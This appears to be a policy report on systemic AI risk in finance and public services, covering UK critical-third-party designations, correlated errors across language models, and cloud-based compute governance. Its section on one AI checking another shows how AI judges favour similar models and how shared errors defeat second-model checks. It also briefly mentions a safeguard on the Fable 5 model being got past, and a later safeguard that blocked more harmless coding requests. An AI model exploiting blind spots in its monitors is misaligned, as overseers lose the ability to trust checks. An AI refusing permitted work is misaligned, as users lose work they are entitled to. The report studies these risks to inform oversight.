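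In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, Parliament's Treasury Committee said it could not understand why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. It also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests for market shocks caused by AI, and asked the FCA for practical guidance on consumer protection and on what senior managers must do to prevent harm from AI. In April the committee complained again that the Treasury would not commit to designating the providers by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

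The Treasury designated the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle from 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added five suppliers of financial data, software and payment services: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) puts the total at nine. The Treasury has met the committee's request on cloud providers, but has not designated any company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

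That may be deliberate. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* quotes the Treasury's plan to designate "only a small number" of suppliers. If banks mostly reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft or Amazon, the regulators already oversee the company that delivers the service. This argument is weaker for banks that buy from OpenAI directly, and it does not cover problems that start inside the model.

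A designated company must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Tech Monitor reports that the company's duties include resilience tests and regular self-assessments. The regulators can demand information, assess the company's resilience and make further rules for it. During a major incident, the company must keep the regulators and the affected firms informed.

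The regime is still being developed. The UK regulators signed a cooperation agreement with their EU counterparts in January 2026 (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026), and both now oversee most of the big cloud companies. The deadline for comments on who should pay for this oversight is 19 January 2027 (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

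Designation could encourage a new kind of trust inheritance if a bank decided that Amazon must be safe because the Bank of England now supervises it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation is not the same as authorisation and that firms must still do their own due diligence and contingency planning.

### Whether the powers reach the model

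HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) limits oversight to "systemic services" that a designated company provides to the financial sector. The announcement names companies rather than products, so it is unclear whether a platform such as Bedrock counts as a systemic service. Excluding Bedrock would be odd if enough banks came to run essential services on it.

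Even then, the regulators would mostly be checking Bedrock's resilience. They could ask whether it would survive another failure in Virginia and whether Amazon tests changes before making them. The answers would be useful to a bank that depends on the platform. But these checks could miss a new model that turns down more good loan applicants than the old one, because that does not interrupt the service.

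Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this problem silent degradation. UK rules already require financial firms to identify their important services and set a limit on how much disruption to each is tolerable, usually as a length of time. Shelby describes a credit model that gradually becomes less accurate after a lender starts serving a new group of customers. No alarm sounds because the model still scores every application on time, but it is "continuously available and continuously wrong". The same can happen when a supplier changes the model. Shelby wants firms to monitor the quality of answers as well as uptime, and to decide in advance how bad the answers must get before the service counts as failed.

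Shelby also points out that existing rules cover AI. The FCA has said that its resilience rules apply to AI as to any other technology, and DORA treats an AI system that supports a financial service as part of the firm's technology. The firm's own duties therefore extend to the model, but the new powers over suppliers are largely limited to infrastructure.

That leaves firms responsible for models they know little about. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this forum on AI in finance, set up by the Bank and the FCA, reported that firms have "limited visibility over model design, performance changes and update schedules". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that no company in the supply chain has all the relevant information. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a bank will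 use it, and the bank doesn't know those weaknesses. The paper proposes keeping the bank primarily responsible but extending regulation to the developers and intermediaries that help create the risk. Microsoft funded the research and has an interest in who carries responsibility, although the proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

### Whether a bank must reassess a replaced model

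The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 sets out how UK banks should manage the risk that a model gives wrong results or that people misuse it. The PRA issued it in 2023 without rules for any particular technology, but deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The PRA expects a bank to satisfy itself that a supplier's model has been validated as strictly as the bank's own models, to validate its own use of the model, and to monitor the results.

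Suppose a bank uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock to help sort loan applications, and Anthropic retires it in favour of Sonnet 5.5. Under SS1/23, the bank would be expected to test whether the new model sorts applications fairly, whatever approvals Amazon holds. The amount of testing would depend on the system's importance, so a tool that tidies up meeting notes would need much less.

SS1/23 sets out supervisors' expectations but does not explicitly require banks to retest after every replacement. It is aimed at banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so smaller banks may fall outside it. It also does not apply to suppliers, so it cannot require them to provide notice of a change or a period of overlap like those in GSA's contract clause.

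Many firms are struggling to meet the expectation. In the 2026 survey, 54 per cent said they had difficulty applying model risk principles to suppliers' models. Only 24 per cent reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77 per cent for those they built themselves, and 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. That last figure is close to a measure of trust inheritance in British finance, though it does not show that the assurances were wrong.

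The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants described contract talks with AI suppliers as slow. This gives even a bank that takes model risk seriously a reason to buy AI models through its existing cloud supplier.

### The case for large providers

An Amazon outage is more likely to make the news than a failed council server, but the fair comparison is between cloud services and what an organisation would otherwise use. The UK government credits cloud services with speeding up development, improving security and helping to replace ageing systems. About 60 per cent of public sector systems now run on them, according to *Government's Cloud First policy is 12* (2025). The government has promoted this policy for years and is hardly neutral, but few small organisations could employ engineers to monitor their systems overnight.

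AWS claims a "strong track record" of keeping its services available, which is plausible even for 2025. A customer whose system was down for the full fourteen and a half hours of the outage, and had no other trouble that year, still had it available 99.8 per cent of the time. To do better, an organisation running its own equipment would have to keep its total downtime from failures, repairs and botched upgrades below fourteen and a half hours a year.

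Supervisors have a different concern, which is that many banks could have outages at once. Suppose that ten banks each lose one of 250 working days a year to computer failures. If each bank has its own system and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two banks have an outage on the same day is only about one in six. If all ten depend on one supplier, they may all have an outage on the same day. Each bank loses one day in either case, but in the second case customers cannot turn to another bank, and payments between banks stop. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, made this point when the first designations were announced, warning that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system."

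Moving to Amazon may make each bank more reliable and still make the banking system more fragile. No bank has much reason to pay to reduce a risk that falls mainly on others, which is the best argument for supervisors to intervene.

### The case for and against using several clouds

The obvious precaution is to run important services on more than one cloud. Form3, the payments company designated in November, already runs its services on several clouds at the same time. Giles Hawkins, its chief legal officer, says this arrangement is built to keep payments moving.

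Maintaining a second cloud as a backup is a considerable burden. The organisation needs staff who understand both clouds, two sets of permissions and two copies of its data, either of which an intruder could steal. It also has to repeat the contract and security work that buying through a single cloud would have avoided. If it leaves the second cloud idle to save money, the system there may be out of date when an emergency comes. And if hundreds of firms switch to the same second cloud at once, that cloud may run short of capacity.

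Backup systems can also cause failures. Amazon's outage began with two copies of a program that AWS had duplicated for safety. Later, automatic switching between locations removed healthy equipment from service, and engineers had to turn the switching off. AWS's customer support system moved to another region as planned, but then blocked customers from opening support cases because another component gave it bad account data. A bank that builds its own system for switching between Amazon and Google should expect to make similar mistakes and will have less experience fixing them.

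A cheaper option is a second region within the same cloud. Customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them during the outage, although the copies were temporarily out of sync with those in Virginia. The sign-in problems show that regions are not completely separate, but those problems lasted an hour or two rather than fourteen hours.

For AI there is a further choice, because an organisation can duplicate the hosting, the model or both.

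| What goes wrong | Same model in another region | Same model on another cloud | Different developer's model on the same cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region fails | Usually helps | Helps | Helps only if it runs in another region |
| The whole cloud fails | No help | Helps | No help |
| A government order withdraws the model | No help | No help | Helps |
| The developer's update makes answers worse | No help once the update reaches both | Helps only if the other cloud still has the old version | Helps if the other model does not make the same errors |

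OpenAI's models are now available on Amazon's and Google's clouds, so customers can more easily host the same model on two clouds, though they should still test it on both. Using a different developer's model as a backup gives wider protection but takes more work to prepare. Few organisations will want to pay for both kinds of backup on every task. A bank's payment system may justify the expense, but staff at an office that uses AI to summarise letters could read the letters themselves during a day's outage.

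## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

In most tests published since 2025, models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions. This limits how much safety a bank gains by keeping a second developer's model in reserve, or an agency by using one AI system to check another's work, because both depend on the models making different mistakes.

### How a shared cause defeats a backup

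Two suppliers may resell the same model, as Amazon and Microsoft do with GPT-6 Astra, so its errors reach both suppliers' customers. Separately built models can also make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats different vendor names as weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models, and evaluate their models on the same tests.

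Safety engineers call correlated failures of this kind common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of them and warn that they can cancel the benefit of duplicate equipment. A simple way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model, which the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes in its handbook. Suppose that each of two systems fails with probability p, and that a share b of those failures has a cause that strikes both. The probability that both fail is about

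bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure. The second is the chance that both systems fail separately on the same case.

If each system gets one case in 100 wrong, p is 0.01.

| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Chance that both systems fail | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | The same |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | About twice as likely |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | Nearly 11 times as likely |
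| 0.5 | 0.00503 | About 50 times as likely |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times as likely |

If two systems each fail on 1% of cases and a tenth of those failures are shared (b = 0.1), an agency that handles 100,000 cases a year should expect both to fail on about 108 of them, compared with 10 if the failures were independent. Halving both failure rates would cut the coincidental double failures to a quarter but the shared ones only to a half.

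The formula assumes that the two systems are equally reliable. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact version for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. For two equally reliable models that rarely make errors, ρ is close to b. With both error rates at 0.01 and ρ at 0.1, the result is 0.00109, almost the same as in the table. Measured correlations therefore give a rough estimate of b.

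### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

In 2021, before today's chatbots, Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), their main result is that sharing an algorithm can leave everyone together worse off even if it is better than any alternative each firm has. If one employer's screening tool overlooks a good applicant, a second employer with the same tool will overlook her too, but it might have noticed her using its own, less accurate method.

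Bommasani and colleagues followed in 2022 with evidence that separately deployed systems can give the same person the same result. Their work is associated with the component-sharing hypothesis, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes as saying that building on the same model or training data makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere. Trust inheritance probably encourages this sharing.

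### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested the hypothesis on a large scale, using two public collections of multiple-choice results and 20 models' ratings of how well CVs matched job descriptions.

| Dataset | Models | Items per model | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
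| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| CVs and job descriptions | 20 | 1,800 pairs | Not applicable, because the models gave ratings | Not applicable |

On the CVs, the researchers compared the models' ratings with human ones and found that the models' deviations were also strongly correlated.

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 points on Helm. Sharing a base architecture raised agreement by nearly 8 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset with that information. Models of similar size also agreed more. Even after the researchers allowed for these factors, pairs of accurate models were especially likely to make the same mistakes.

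A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so a customer who used one for a second opinion on the other would have been badly misled.

These agreement rates cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of b. They matter most to an organisation that compares two models' answers and investigates only the differences. It would have missed the errors on about 60 per cent of the Helm questions that both models got wrong.

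### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models show the same pattern as the older ones in that study. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers estimate that the three models together supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

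Errors were about as closely correlated between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The difficulty of the questions, as measured by weaker models' results, did not explain the correlation. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68 per cent of the time, below their average individual score of 71 per cent.

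Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. No system that chooses among the models' answers can get those problems right. A statistical model that allowed for the correlation between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2 per cent. Because the observed rate is based on just 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

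A majority vote may miss an answer that one of the models gets right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87 per cent picked the same wrong option.

Using different models does help in some tests. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent. This was less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, but groups of programs from a single model did worse.

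People share mistakes too. Nogueira and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers read an ambiguous specification the same way. The overlap may be larger among AI models, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

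### When one AI checks another

An agency with 30 days to evaluate a successor model may want to have another AI mark the model's answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined how fair such marking is. Nine AI judges decided, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. The researchers compared these marks with how closely each model's multiple-choice answers matched the judge's, beyond what the two models' accuracy would explain.

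Models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent against 41). The preference persisted when the researchers controlled for accuracy, and judges also favoured similar models from other families. Excluding a developer's own models from the judging is therefore not enough to make the results neutral.

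Kim and colleagues also found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts the mistakes it shares with them. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers wrong where it would have made a mistake. An agency that used its old model to mark a better successor could therefore underrate the new one. If the same developer made both models, their similarity could instead raise the successor's marks. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against answers known to be correct.

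Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. As models improve, people find it harder to spot their errors and rely more on AI checks, so the overlap grows as those checks become more important. The researchers could not establish what causes the similarity, and they measured it only on multiple-choice questions.

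Suppose an agency has a frontier model choose between two replies to a claimant and a second model check the choice. A person reviews the case only if the models disagree. The table applies Gorbett and colleagues' formula to rounded averages from Hossain and colleagues' 400 pairs. In that data, frontier models erred about 8 per cent of the time and small open-weight models (models anyone can download) about 34 per cent.

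| Second model | Correlation with the first model's errors | Share of the first model's errors it exposes | Share of correct choices it wrongly disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary independent model with 8% errors | 0 | 92% | 8% |
| Another frontier model | 0.56 | About 40% | About 4% |
| Small open-weight model | 0.07 | About 55% | About 33% |

The weaker model would catch more errors, but staff would also have to review about a third of the correct choices. The other frontier model would create much less review work but would miss more than half of the errors. Which is better depends on how serious a mistake would be and how many staff can review disagreements.

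Choosing a model from another family doesn't reliably reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of 15 open-weight models by reading each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. With one method of reading it, different-family pairs had less correlated errors than same-family pairs (0.26 against 0.36), but accepted nearly as many false claims together (8.9 per cent against 9.8). With another method, different-family pairs accepted slightly more false claims together than same-family pairs.

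Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The agency gives both models a statement and its opposite, such as "the letter arrived before the deadline" and "the letter did not arrive before the deadline". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. The check cannot detect cases where both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

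### Why insurers struggle to price shared losses

Insurers depend more than most businesses on their customers' losses being independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a £1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, and if they are independent, the chance of more than 20 is below two in 1,000. Suppose instead that a tenth of each firm's risk comes from one shared model. The insurer still expects about ten claims a year on average, but each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that all the firms will claim at once, for a total of £1 billion, which is far more than premiums based only on the average would cover.

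Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements about their cover. Several products cover invented answers or a gradual loss of accuracy, but none covers the combined losses of many policyholders when one developer's model fails. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not easily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

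Insurers lack the data to estimate such losses. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any of the AI products, and two of the main sellers had offered cover for less than two years. Bonds that pay out after a disaster can spread extreme losses, but they need a measurable trigger, and the length of an outage may be a poor measure of policyholders' losses.

Leung and colleagues mention a regulator pulling a model from the market as one possible cause of shared losses. The second version of their paper is dated 12 June 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of a US government order. They would count it as evidence against their concern if a major failure at a developer caused widespread losses but did not disrupt the insurance market. Without claims data, outsiders cannot tell whether the June withdrawal was such a case.

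Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that more than 80 per cent of deployments depend on three model providers. They argue that past insurance claims will be a poor guide to future ones, because the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. They advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the market for dedicated policies, but this exclusion would narrow what those policies cover.

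Many businesses may not know whether they are insured against AI failures. Trout and colleagues say that most of insurers' AI exposure comes from older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A bank that relies on a second AI supplier to protect it from a bad model should check whether its insurance would pay if both models failed.

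### The case for shared models

Raghavan, who helped start the debate, has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that several common objections fail and that the others are not decisive in general. For instance, they doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are rejected everywhere.

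Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations support both sides. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants and chose their AI models at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly and independently, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better because they had more offers to choose from. Among the markets that used AI, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

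A shared model also makes correction faster. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day. If a thousand organisations had each maintained their own flawed model, each would have had to find and fix the fault, and some never would have. But somebody has to notice the error first, which is harder when every model a customer might compare gives the same answer. A correction can also have side effects for all users, as when Anthropic's new safeguard for Fable 5 blocked more harmless coding requests.

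The range of models on hosting platforms was useful when the June order withdrew two of them, but it protects less against wrong answers if customers replace one leading model with another. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five open-weight models to six frontier models roughly doubled the independent evidence. However, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right slightly more often than a majority vote of the mixed group (93.3 per cent against 91.5).

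### From benchmark errors to real losses

Benchmarks can exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Flawed questions like these were rare overall, but they were concentrated where models seemed to agree most strongly on a mistake. Multiple-choice tests also supply plausible wrong answers that a model might not have produced without them.

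When Chen asked difficult science questions without multiple-choice options, every model tested still failed on the same 12.7 per cent. Multiple-choice tests may therefore hide some shared ignorance, because a model that doesn't know the answer can guess correctly.

Programming competitions provide evidence closer to practical results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI assistants were making code more uniform in style, but programmers still approached problems in different ways. Competitions with more similar entries had larger collective falls in score when the organisers applied hidden tests. This fits the theory, although competition scores do not measure financial losses.

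These studies count shared errors but don't measure how much harm those errors would do. Two models count as failing together whether they both misplace the same comma or both stop the same claimant's payments. The experiments are good evidence against assuming that models fail independently, but they don't provide a value of b for benefit claims or loan applications.

An organisation can estimate its own value of b by collecting 50 cases that the first model is known to have got wrong and giving them to the second. If the failures were independent, the second model would probably get none or one of them wrong. With b at 0.1, it would get about five wrong. A random sample would have to be much larger. With p at 0.01 and b at 0.1, the organisation would have to check more than 9,000 cases to find ten that both models got wrong. The estimate from the 50 cases may be too low if they come from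 caseworkers' corrections, because the mistakes that people notice may also be the ones a second model is least likely to repeat.

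## The proposal to oversee AI through cloud providers

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run it. An organisation can test a model on its own cases, but no government could do that for every organisation that uses AI. A government that watched the hardware would have far fewer places to check, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips or rent them out in large numbers. A regulator can also find and count chips and keep them from a particular buyer.

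*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Banks already play a similar role when they check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. The proposal would supplement the rules for developers and would apply only to customers who use enough computing power to build or run frontier models.

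The proposal mainly covers companies that rent out chips. It leaves out services such as Amazon Bedrock that offer ready-made models, although Heim and colleagues note that the same methods could help a government regulate those too.

### Four roles for a provider

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from theft and attack | Good enough against opportunists, but not against expert attackers with ample resources |
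| Keeping records | Store basic data on who uses how much computing power | Highly feasible, since providers already do this |
| Verifying | Check who customers are and whether their use matches what they declare | Likely feasible for identity, type of work and amount of computing |
| Enforcing | Limit or end service to customers who break the rules | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for one model among a customer's private work |

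Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before they train a model above a certain size. The cloud provider would ask for proof of that notice before it gave the developer access to the chips, then compare the developer's actual use with what it had declared. If the two didn't match, the provider would ask for an explanation, as a bank does with an unusual transfer, and refer the case to the regulator if the answer was unsatisfactory. The regulator could then order the provider to cut the developer off.

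A regulator could act on the provider's own checks or on other information, such as a tip from the police. A provider that found a violation could report it without ending the service.

### What a provider can and cannot see

Providers hold customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. They record which chips a customer rents and for how long for billing, and measure power use and network traffic to keep the machines running. Some also track how hard each chip is working. They don't normally inspect or keep a customer's code or training data.

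The billing records are enough to estimate how much computing a customer could have done:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34 per cent of their peak speed. The same calculation with Nvidia's published peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives about 38,000 chips, and very few customers rent even that many.

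A provider cannot tell one large training run from several small ones by the total alone, but it could look at patterns of use. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet. In one set of experiments cited in the paper, software sorted AI jobs by type with 95 per cent accuracy, but under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre.

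Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, ten of them reportable, and misjudged 5 per cent of the reportable jobs and 5 per cent of the rest, it would flag about 50 jobs wrongly and nine or ten correctly. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to collect declarations from customers and follow up doubtful cases.

A cloud provider can't tell from usage patterns which data a developer trained on or whether it ran a required safety test. Confidential computing might eventually help. It runs work in a sealed area of a chip that can confirm certain facts about the work without exposing the rest, so a developer could prove it had run a test without handing over the model. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this for commercial use.

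Enforcement against a single model is practical on a model hosting platform, though not on rented chips, because the provider knows which model answers each call. Amazon has this information for the models it runs on Bedrock, and in June 2026 it removed two of Anthropic's models for every customer at once. But Amazon can know that GPT-6 Astra answered a benefits agency's request without knowing whether the answer was right.

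### The draft rule on foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have given cloud providers a role in overseeing AI. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The government could also have required a provider to restrict foreign customers, or whole countries, with a record of using American clouds for cyberattacks.

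Critics of this approach said that checking every foreign customer would do little to stop attackers and would harm privacy and American providers' competitiveness. Heim and colleagues wanted to check far fewer customers, only those working at the frontier of AI, but to include American ones. Dangerous models can come from domestic developers too, and the government was relying on those developers to report their own training runs.

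The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the draft's main basis for requiring reports on AI training. The identity checks also rested on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, which remained in force. The department could still have completed that part of the rule, but the government would have learned only who was renting computing power, not what they were training.

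### What the accord and the bills ask of cloud companies

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves AI developers to check themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three big American cloud companies, did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

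The text is under 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company promises to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models" during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator and to have a board committee oversee the results.

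These promises cover a company's own models. Google has to monitor Gemini, but none of the four points requires Google Cloud to check what its customers train on rented chips, or to examine the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its catalogue. Amazon would have no such duty as a host even if it had signed.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed on dates. Each is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

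Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. The companies already take, or had previously promised, some of the measures. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that putting "so much faith in self-policing" was risky after the year's hacking incidents.

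Congress could go further than the accord, which states that its steps might later become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

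Those central duties would apply to Google, Microsoft and Amazon as developers of their own models. As hosts, they would be affected mostly indirectly, since they could hardly keep selling a model that the regulator had blocked. This falls far short of requiring them to check on other developers.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's 2025 dispute over an Israeli military customer is a useful test of the idea, although it concerned stored phone calls rather than the training of a frontier model. On 6 August, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The report drew on leaked company documents and sources inside both Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

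Microsoft described its dealings with Israel's defence ministry as a standard commercial relationship. It knew who the customer was, what services the ministry bought and where the data was held, but said it had not known that the unit was storing civilians' calls. In May, after an earlier review, the company had said it found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

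After the Guardian's report, Microsoft brought in the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers used Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, and did not open the customer's files. They found support for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft turned off the subscriptions involved because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

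Microsoft could therefore confirm a lot without reading anyone's data, much as Heim and colleagues expected. But the company looked for the right thing only after journalists and leaks prompted it to. A large storage bill isn't evidence of surveillance, because lawful archives can also take up a lot of space. A limit on training would be easier to check because it directly restricts the amount of computing.

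Enforcement was effective but narrow. Microsoft could stop providing the services, and did so 50 days after the story appeared. But it had no power over copies of the data held elsewhere, and according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands before the services stopped.

### Providers with a stake in the developers

A handful of cloud providers could let a regulator see most frontier training, and each of them serves several developers. These providers also sell the developers' models and own stakes in the developers. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, described these ties in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

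The cloud companies had obtained significant rights to equity and revenue. Some also had rights to be consulted, or a degree of control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large share of the investment on their investor's cloud. FTC staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and give the investors sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. Some terms have since changed, and OpenAI can now sell its products on any cloud.

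The company best placed to notice that a developer has broken a rule may therefore lose the most by reporting it. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's access to its chips, it would damage its own investment, lose a large cloud customer and perhaps have less to sell on Bedrock. Heim and colleagues acknowledge "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where a provider and a developer are partners or the same firm. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and, if necessary, limits on the partnerships.

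However, a financial stake doesn't always keep a provider silent. Amazon's researchers found the way past Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Without reports from providers, regulators would usually have to rely on reports from developers alone, who have an even more direct interest. A regulator that receives both can at least compare them.

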